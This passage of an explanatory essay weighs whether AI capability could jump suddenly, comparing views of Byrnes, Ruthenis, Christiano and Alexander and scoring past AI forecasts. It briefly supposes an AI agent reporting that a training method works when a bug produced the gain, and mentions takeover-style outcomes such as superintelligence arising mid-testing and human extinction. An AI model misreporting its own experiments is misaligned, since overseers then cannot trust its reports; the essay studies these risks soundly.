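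A fixed delay in each generation can limit how much AI speeds up its own development, even when each generation greatly speeds up research. Suppose the first generation takes 10 months of research and 2 months of training and testing, and each generation halves the research time for the next, while training and testing still take 2 months. Successive generations then take 12, 7, 4.5, 3.25 and about 2.6 months, getting closer to 2 months but never falling below it. Progress therefore levels off at about six times its initial speed, unless each generation also brings a larger improvement than the last.

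*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models this delay mathematically as the generation time. Growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. The paper concludes that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But it also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which could still be far too fast for governments or safety researchers to keep up with.

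The reply to the LessWrong argument is that fast AI researchers could shorten the delay. They might find ways to reach the same ability with less training, or to improve an existing network instead of training a new one. Post-training and better harnesses already raise a model's abilities without a new network. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months, so the gap between models can be short, although the published accounts don't include how much of the training each one repeated.

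This reply gives reason to doubt that the present delay is fixed, but it doesn't show that the delay can vanish. Chips take time to run calculations, and somebody has to test a new model before trusting it to help develop the next one. An explosion in AI capability over a weekend is therefore very hard to reconcile with present methods, but several years' worth of progress in one year is not.

### Which failures would block the loop?

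A programming failure does the least damage when a person or a test can detect it quickly. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends ten minutes checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. At that success rate, the researcher spends an average of 10 minutes plus 54% of 180 minutes, or 107 minutes, and so works 1.7 times as fast even though the agent usually fails. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average rises to 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand from the start.

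Most of the programming failures that critics cite therefore slow the loop down without stopping it. When an agent gives up on a long job, writes clumsy code or needs three attempts, developers have to spend more money and attention on the work. They will spend less if agents become more reliable, or if checking the work becomes easier, even if the agents don't improve.

Hidden errors are much more dangerous to the loop than obvious ones. An agent might report that a new training method works when a bug in its experiment produced the gain. If researchers discover this only after a large training run, they lose weeks of work and the use of thousands of chips. Running more agents would produce more false leads, and people would still have to check everything. An AI that couldn't reliably report its own experiments could hardly take over the research, even if it wrote code well.

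Agents with poor judgment about what to study can still make research several times faster, because people can supply that judgment. But the work left to people then limits the speed-up, however well the agents program. A runaway speed-up would need AI that chooses research directions about as well as people do, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues fell short of that.

An agent's inability to carry a research project from start to finish is therefore weaker evidence against a jump than the earlier worked example implied. In that example, the failure had a probability of 0.30 if a jump were coming within two years and 0.90 if not, which cut the chance of a jump from 10% to 3.6%. METR's findings suggest that AI can already speed up research while still failing this test. If that raises the 0.30 to 0.60, the failure lowers the chance only to 6.9%.

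## Could the jump come from a different kind of AI?

Bouchard reasons that language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, so AGI must be far away. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, also thinks language models lack something essential, but he expects a very sudden jump when somebody finds it. If he is right, language models could keep failing in the same ways until another kind of AI overtakes them.

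### What Byrnes thinks is missing

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes notes that no AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do this. If people were like present AI, he writes, they could do parts of the work but would need angels to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. He expects language models will never be able to do the whole job, whatever harnesses and post-training developers add.

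Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that some other method would work. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is rather small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people, whose brains evolved on the African savannah, went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes attributes most of this to the cortex, which he describes as a single learning procedure repeated about 100 million times with little variation. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet.

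The brain proves that a physical system can learn this way. It is weaker evidence that people will find the method easy to copy or adjust, because the human brain evolved only after an enormous number of animals with other brains had lived and died. Byrnes himself notes that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict each other, and that none has led to a simulation with practical use.

He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, while brains get theirs from reinforcement learning and planning. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but a language model trained on data without grammatical language would not.

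The clearest practical difference is that a person keeps learning on the job, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once developers release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories. He can check the clues tattooed on his body, but he never gets better at anything. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that copying people's output cannot teach a model to learn continually as they do. If a language model kept training on its own experience, he writes, the learning would come from the training code, not from imitation. He leaves open whether such a system could work.

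There is no sharp distinction between a new kind of AI and an improved language model. If a modest addition to existing models let them learn continually, the companies already running them could adopt it quickly, and the jump would come from what people now call language models.

Byrnes has kept his view through a period of fast progress. In early 2026 he told Liron, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, that he had never made a firm prediction but supposed he would have been surprised by how much language models could now do. He no longer says that they will "plateau". He points out that chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do anything else. He still expects language models to struggle more the further a task is from their training data.

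### From unimpressive to superhuman in two years

Byrnes's case for a sudden jump depends on how much work remains once the new kind of AI starts to look promising. He estimates between 0 and 30 person-years of research from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. If 60 researchers could divide 30 person-years evenly, they would finish in six months.

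He expects so little work because of how the new AI would learn. A language model becomes useful early by copying what people already know, and then has trouble going beyond it. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far above any human. He thinks an AI that reached human understanding without imitation could likewise keep improving with more training time.

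The new AI would also need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computing power that developers spent on language models in 2022. Training might take a couple of weeks. The chips that companies have bought for language models could then run hundreds of millions of copies, each thinking at human speed.

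From these estimates, he expects the new AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman in two years at most. The change might even happen within one training run, in which case it could take place within a week. He thinks the developers might still be testing the system when it became superintelligent, before anyone had sold it or used it much.

None of this requires AI to speed up its own development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has expressed the speed of AI progress as a ratio:

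rate of improvement = effort applied to improving AI / difficulty of improving it

People who expect language models to improve themselves explosively think both effort and difficulty will rise, but effort will rise faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low, so an ordinary amount of effort will be enough. Self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

He acknowledges that he doesn't defend his two most important premises in the essay, that language models will never become superintelligent and that the new AI will need so little computing power, though he links to earlier work for the second. An error in the computing estimate would barely weaken his argument. Even if the new AI needed 1,000 times more computing power than he estimates, it would need only as much as a language model did in 2022, which large companies can easily provide.

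The estimate of research effort is less certain. Nobody has built such a system, so the estimate rests mainly on Byrnes's picture of how brains work. If crossing the gap took 3,000 person-years instead of 30, a thousand researchers would need three years, and the rest of the world would have time to notice.

The view also supports the claim that a jump would be fast more than the claim that one is near. Byrnes expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years" and stresses that nobody knows. If someone who accepts this range assigns a 10% chance to the first five years, spread evenly, the chance of a jump within two years is 4%.

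### Which of Ruthenis's predictions have held up?

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes about AI risk, made more testable claims in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He expected language models to become reliable tools for fixed tasks but to fail outside them, and he expected reinforcement learning to help little where answers are hard to check. He thought the models' abilities covered something like a scattered set of solved problems and close variants of them, so a model might do one task very well and fail at another that anyone capable of the first could also do.

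His claim about checking has held up best. In METR's tests of November 2026, models were still much weaker at tasks that required judgment than at tasks a computer can score.

The claim about fixed environments has held up less well, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. However, those games don't test the vague and open-ended work that Ruthenis most doubted models could do.

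He also predicted that language models would raise productivity mainly as tools directed by senior programmers, and he thought reports of tenfold gains were greatly overstated. METR found that AI mostly assisted staff at Anthropic, as he predicted, but still credited AI with most of the company's acceleration. Ruthenis was therefore probably too pessimistic about how much difference the models would make.

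Some of his predictions are hard to score. He wrote that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had on GPT-4, and that later models would bring "meaningless benchmark jumps". GPT-5 had a time horizon of three hours, compared with o1's 40 minutes, but someone who already considers benchmark gains meaningless would not count this against him. He had also noticed that OpenAI planned to use the name GPT-5 for something other than a much larger GPT-4.

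He made an exception for mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though they did not beat its hardest tier until September 2026. He did not expect models to "solve" mathematics in general, and wrote that his other predictions might be invalid if they did. Mathematics is not solved, but by November 2026 Claude had reportedly helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

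Ruthenis had by then weakened the exception. In a later set of scenarios, written when models were only beginning to help with research mathematics, he argued that they could automate formal proofs without becoming generally intelligent. They can consider far more at once than a person can and draw on far more known results, so they might solve very hard problems without inventing new concepts. The distinction is reasonable, but it removes a test he had set for himself.

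The scenarios differ in whether language models are, or could become, generally intelligent. Ruthenis attached rough probabilities and warned against taking them too literally.

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Language models are already generally intelligent and keep improving smoothly | 5% |
| They are not, but at some point they abruptly become so | 10% |
| They never do, but they can still automate research on language models | 5% |
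| They never do, and cannot automate that research either | 80% |

In the second scenario, a change in how the network works would eliminate a whole class of silly mistakes at once. Baherwani and colleagues saw small networks gain single skills in about this way. Before the change, models would keep failing simple riddles just as they would if they were never going to improve, so an observer could not tell from the failures whether an improvement was coming.

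Ruthenis gives an 80% probability to the most disappointing scenario for language models, but he expects someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thinks that by default everybody will die within a year of that. In *A Bear Case* he guessed that the remaining insights would take 5 to 15 years. Later he called even ten years implausibly long.

### Does a missing ingredient mean a long wait?

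*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. Many people think, according to the post, that if language models cannot do this, and neither larger models nor tools can make up for it, then dangerous AGI is at least one major breakthrough away. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, held that language models would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became.

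The post offered three pieces of evidence against generality, and all three have weakened. The first was the Blocksworld planning test, especially its disguised version. When o1-preview later did much better on both versions, the author added a note saying this should move readers significantly towards thinking that language models can reason generally. The disguises were also unfair, because some had one object "feast" another and some replaced words with random letters that people could hardly follow either. The second was the models' failure at the ARC puzzles, but later models solved most of a harder version. The third was a test of scheduling trips and meetings, but a reader found so many errors in it that the author advised treating it with scepticism.

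The network design behind language models doesn't rule out general reasoning either. The post cites a proof that this design can in principle carry out such reasoning if it writes out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't show that training will produce general reasoning, but anyone who claims language models can never reason generally needs an argument about training or data.

A reader of the post questioned whether a missing ingredient means a long wait for very powerful AI. If language models lack some "magic sauce", the reader wrote, smaller systems that have it might compete with them, and very powerful AI could arrive sooner than the trend in language models suggests. Learning that language models lack such an ingredient makes the arrival date more uncertain in both directions.

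In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander makes a similar point about two prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander replies that neither view implies much about when AGI will arrive.

He estimates the date with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for t years can expect to last about t more. One version of the rule gives

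chance of a change within r years = r / (t + r)

The design behind language models dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote. The chance of an advance of similar size within three years is then 3/12, or 25%. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, by his count, and the same formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years. The chances of these two kinds of advance within two years are 18% and 11%, respectively.

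These percentages are more useful as an argument against complacency than as a forecast. The rule uses only age, and an advance as important as the present network design might not be the one that AGI requires. If only one in three such advances led to AGI, the 18% would fall to 6%. Alexander's list of landmarks also has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010, so progress in this field can stall for a long time, though he thinks the growing number of researchers makes a quicker advance more likely now.

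Like Byrnes, Alexander expects developers to exploit a new method quickly because they already have the chips. It took five years to get from the 2017 design to ChatGPT, and he says most of that time went into scaling it up. But he doesn't expect a jump. Companies have little reason to risk a new method while language models keep improving, so he thinks a new one would most likely take over where language models stop and continue at about the same rate. Whether a new kind of AI would cause a jump therefore depends on how much better it would be than the AI it replaced.

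### Christiano's case for gradual change

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has long argued that AI will have large economic effects before growth becomes explosive. The usual reason is that people build a poor version of a technology before a good one, and the poor version can still be worth paying for. If AI that could transform the economy would be worth trillions of dollars, many companies will look for it, and somebody should find and sell weaker versions first.

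Byrnes accepts that valuable technologies rarely appear out of nowhere, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, which had gone unproved for decades despite a $1 million prize. Even if the proof reported in November 2026 is sound, the example shows that clever people can look for an idea for a long time without finding it. But a language model helped find the proof, and Byrnes expects such models to help no more in discovering a new kind of AI than other research software does. The proof is only partial evidence against him, because a proof is much easier to check than a new theory of learning.

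They also disagree about what would slow the new AI down. Christiano thinks that advantages such as more chips, higher speed and easy copying could make up for an AI's other weaknesses well before it reached human level, so it would become useful gradually. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle took years to remove and meanwhile let the AI do impressive things but kept it below superintelligence. He can't think of such an obstacle. A reader of his essay suggested memory and continual learning, on the grounds that they would work badly at first and improve slowly.

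In a 2023 exchange with Byrnes, Christiano proposed a way to test the two views. If change is gradual, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. A sudden takeoff could begin when they earn anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year. Suppose that, on the sudden view, takeoff is equally likely to begin in each of the six factors of ten in that range. When AI revenue reaches $1 billion a year without a takeoff, two of the six have passed. The probability of this was 2/3 on the sudden view and nearly 1 on the gradual view, so the odds should move towards gradual change by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3, and at $1 trillion it would be 6.

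Byrnes rejected the calculation because he doesn't regard language models as early versions of AGI. He said his view of takeoff implies nothing about their revenue, just as conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. He added that anyone could have predicted the first billion dollars in revenue, since translation alone is worth about $60 billion a year.

Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff does involve language models. If they transformed the world before AGI arrived, the change would have been gradual whatever happened next. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff must expect language models' impact to level off somewhere, and he asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. Byrnes said he would have to think more about where the limit was. Christiano made the stronger case in this part of the exchange, although the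 even spread of probability was his own assumption, not Byrnes's prediction.

Christiano also conceded that no similar evidence could support a sudden takeoff before it happened. If one person expects the world to end at a fixed date and another expects it to end at a random moment before then, every uneventful day is evidence for the first person's view. This follows from what the two people believe and doesn't make the test unfair.

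A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay thought the massive investment in AI so far should shift the odds towards the gradual view by about two to one, because the gradual view predicts such investment before AI becomes superhuman, while the sudden view predicts nothing either way. Someone who gave the sudden view a 10% chance would then lower it to 5%, and someone who gave it 90% would lower it to 82%, so people who already feel sure would still disagree.

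The same commenter gave only about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the sudden view, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. But the commenter gave about a 20% chance to some sudden advance, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI became vastly superhuman. So someone can reject the "brain in a box in a basement" of Byrnes's subtitle and still think AI might advance suddenly.

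The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a different lesson from the economic record in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argues that companies outside programming use AI so little because it lacks the necessary abilities, and that blaming slow adoption is an excuse. If he is right, revenue is a fair measure of what AI can do, as Christiano's test requires. Patel still agrees with Byrnes that current AI is missing something, and he expects AGI within a decade or two.

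### What each view predicts about failures

| View | Failures expected before a jump | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Language models never manage long, novel projects without help | A language model builds a large company by itself |
| Ruthenis's abrupt scenario | Silly mistakes continue until one generation of models stops making them | The mistakes fade steadily over many generations |
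| Christiano | Failures become rarer while revenue grows | Superhuman AI appears with little economic impact beforehand |

A language model's failure today is good evidence about how far away explosive growth is only if the third view is right. If Byrnes is right, we would expect the failure however close explosive growth was.

In the earlier example of agents that cannot carry out a research project, suppose the 10% chance of a jump within two years consists of a 6% chance that language models produce it and a 4% chance that another kind of AI does. The agents still fail with probability 0.30 if language models are about to produce a jump and 0.90 if no jump is coming. The probability is also 0.90 if the jump is coming from another kind of AI, because language models are then no better than they would be without a jump.

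| Outcome within two years | Before seeing the failure | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump from language models | 6% | 2.1% |
| Jump from another kind of AI | 4% | 4.2% |
| No jump | 90% | 93.8% |

The failure cuts the chance of a jump from language models by almost two thirds but leaves the chance from another source essentially unchanged. The total falls from 10% to 6.3%. It would fall to 3.6% if language models were the only possible source. After enough such failures, nearly all the remaining risk would come from methods that tests of language models don't measure.

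Failures might even raise that risk over a longer period. Alexander expects that if language models stopped improving, companies with enormous computing power would start looking for another kind of AI. But investors might instead lose interest and stop funding such research.

Evidence about Byrnes's kind of jump has to come from research on methods other than language models. If a new kind of AI starts to look impressive at some point in the two years before it becomes superhuman, then the lack of an impressive rival today makes such a jump in the next two years less likely. For example, if the warning is equally likely to be any length from zero to two years, and a jump in the next two years is equally likely to come at any time in that period, then half of such jumps would already have given some sign. Seeing no sign would cut a 4% chance of a jump in that period to about 2%.

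## How have past forecasts of AI progress turned out?

Any estimate of the probability of a jump within two years is a forecast. Many earlier forecasts of AI progress gave dates that have now passed, so we can check how far off they were and in which direction.

### The first tournaments

In August 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes for predicting scores on two benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, the best model at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%.

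In a post drafted with Kelsey Piper for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters competing for money had underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as computing power.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems then achieved, as listed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

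| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four forecasts were poor, but the mistakes aren't independent, because someone who underestimated language models in general would probably get all four wrong.

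The participants were too optimistic about another technology, carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000.

On the 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophes by 2100, so a good record on benchmarks is little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust.

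### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a regular survey that the Institute started in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The Institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They mostly forecast far smaller changes than the heads of AI companies were warning about.

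One panel member, the writer Benjamin Todd, later scored his own and other people's forecasts. Several of the figures below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, explained what went wrong with one of her forecasts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | What happened |
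|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Cotra | 24 hours | About 12 hours in February, about a working week in September |
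| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain and only half of her forecast, but ten months remained. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. In March she guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure horizons that long. The September figure lies between her two forecasts, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

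The panel's forecast of the 80% horizon became outdated even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute collected answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The best horizon when the survey began was 1.5 hours, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Some of the misses are smaller than they look. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the programming score came from only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. This raised the best single score from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from 20% to 33%.

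FrontierMath changed between the forecast and the result. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a model that scored 94% on the corrected problems would have scored about 55% on the originals. Todd's forecast of 32% would still have been much too low.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. Their median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd points out that nobody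 has formally validated it yet, and that doing so could take several years. If the solution is correct, the median forecast was almost three decades too late. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

Predictions of specific achievements can be hard to score even when the evidence is public. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she decided that the prediction had failed, then found that the case was less clear than she had assumed.

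Forecasters have also done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports 421 people's predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. They were 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. On SWE-bench Verified they predicted 88%, seven points above the best model's score.

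Most of the 421 forecasters came from the audience of an AI newsletter and its social media account, and half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That may explain why they expected more progress than LEAP's experts did. But within the group, people who expected such machines later forecast about as accurately as those who expected them sooner. A person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is far away.

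### Forecasts that came too early

AI progress has been slower than the scenario *AI 2027* predicted. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 with many numerical predictions for specific dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on those measures through the end of 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026, they had raised their estimate to about 75% based on further data. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months to arrive at 65% of the predicted pace and 32 months at 75%.

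These percentages depend on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories of prediction. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, they got a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was well behind schedule, mainly because the scenario's starting estimate of it was too high.

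The scenario's revenue forecast for 2026 was too low. Todd notes that its leading AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was then earning about $65 billion. The scenario describes what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, not their median forecast. Lifland's own median date for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030. So a pace of 75% means that AI fell behind the scenario, but much less far behind what Lifland expected overall.

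Some company leaders' forecasts were further off. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks 12 prominent predictions, had graded five by August and rated four of them as misses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman had expected agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was a prediction about radiologists.

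Todd judges company leaders' forecasts more favourably. He thinks that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected in six would have done fairly well. Both assessments can be right, because the website counts a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. Its selection also favours misses, because a claim that something will happen by 2025 can be proved wrong in 2025, but nobody can confirm before the 2030s that Yann LeCun was right to put human-level AI a decade away.

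The website's only hit was Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he still thought it would probably not happen, so the result is a weak reason to trust his other forecasts.

### Better models and a changed world

In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. According to the AI Forecast Ledger, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. This shows that his advice was wrong, but not whether software became better than radiologists at reading scans. Hospitals might need more radiologists even if it had.

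The political writer Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly right, which makes the lack of visible disruption, such as economic growth and job losses, more puzzling.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption takes longest, because people and organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes can do serious harm in fields such as medicine. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland compares AI ability to a battery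 that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that ability grows faster than its effects on the world.

The forecasting record partly supports this distinction. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

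Revenue is the main exception. The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, whereas the threefold growth that the bolder forecasters assumed would have brought it to only $19 billion.

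AI revenue can grow fast while the economy changes little, because revenue of $100 billion a year is less than 0.1% of the world's output. Forecasters who expected slow adoption were right about the economy as a whole, but the first customers adopted AI faster than they expected.

Adoption can also be quick where AI suddenly becomes good enough for a particular group. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 4% of new preprints in April 2026 and 25% in August. In 6% of the August papers, they credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

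### Adding points to a curve

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. One is that he treated a gain of two percentage points as the same amount of progress wherever it occurred. On many benchmarks, scores follow an S-shaped curve, and the quantity that rises steadily is closer to the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of questions that the model gets right. The table shows an invented benchmark on which the odds of a right answer double every three months, starting from a score of 2%. The last column shows the score someone would have predicted six months earlier by assuming that it would rise by as many points over the next six months as it had over the previous six.

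| Month | Actual score | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | |
| 6 | 8% | |
| 12 | 25% | 13% |
| 18 | 57% | 42% |
| 24 | 84% | 89% |
| 30 | 95% | 111% |

A straight-line forecast is too low while scores are climbing towards the middle of the range and too high near the top. This may be why forecasters underestimated many new benchmarks but overestimated SWE-bench Verified, where the top score was already 72% when some of them made their forecasts.

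A better method might have predicted FrontierMath scores well, but its forecast depends heavily on the starting score. The best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, and 40.7% a year later. Extending that growth in log-odds for another nine months gives a forecast of 91% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. If the trend starts from o3's own score of 24%, the same method predicts only 55%. The errors in the original problems also distort the earlier scores, so this is weak evidence about whether progress sped up in 2026.

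### Old trends and new methods

Todd's other reason is that he expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between what the two trends implied. Cotra's 24 hours was a similar compromise. The caution was reasonable because a year of fast progress can be luck, but the faster trend continued.

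A small error in forecasting a trend can cause a large error in forecasting a benchmark score. Suppose a forecaster expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by 11 points a year, halfway between the old rate of 8 and the recent rate of 14. If the recent rate continued, the forecast would be 4.5 points too low after 18 months, or about four months behind. On the invented benchmark above, a forecast four months behind would give a score of 34% at month 18 instead of the actual 57%.

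Other forecasts failed because a new method appeared. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who forecast before o3 was announced. Extrapolating from earlier scores would not have predicted o3's 24%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the leap. People who forecast after the announcement gave much higher numbers, which held up.

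### The Bio Anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report, the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s, was wrong mainly about one number. The report estimated when companies could afford to train AGI. Cotra averaged several guesses about how much computation this would take, based on comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then projected the growth of effective computing power, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

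In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander thinks the premises of Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast have held up remarkably well. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate Alexander uses is 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

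That difference compounds. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as GPT-3 did (an invented figure) and companies use 3.6 times as much computing power each year. Reaching AGI would then take 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% each year, but under 12 if they improve threefold each year.

Cotra based her figure mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as AGI. Her adjustment went in the wrong direction, because later research found faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the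 model than on any other.

Nobody can yet check the predicted date, because AGI has not arrived. Alexander compares it with current opinion, which he places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In spring 2026, the median forecast from the Institute's expert panel was still 2050, though for a demanding definition of AGI.

### Did the pessimists reason from failures?

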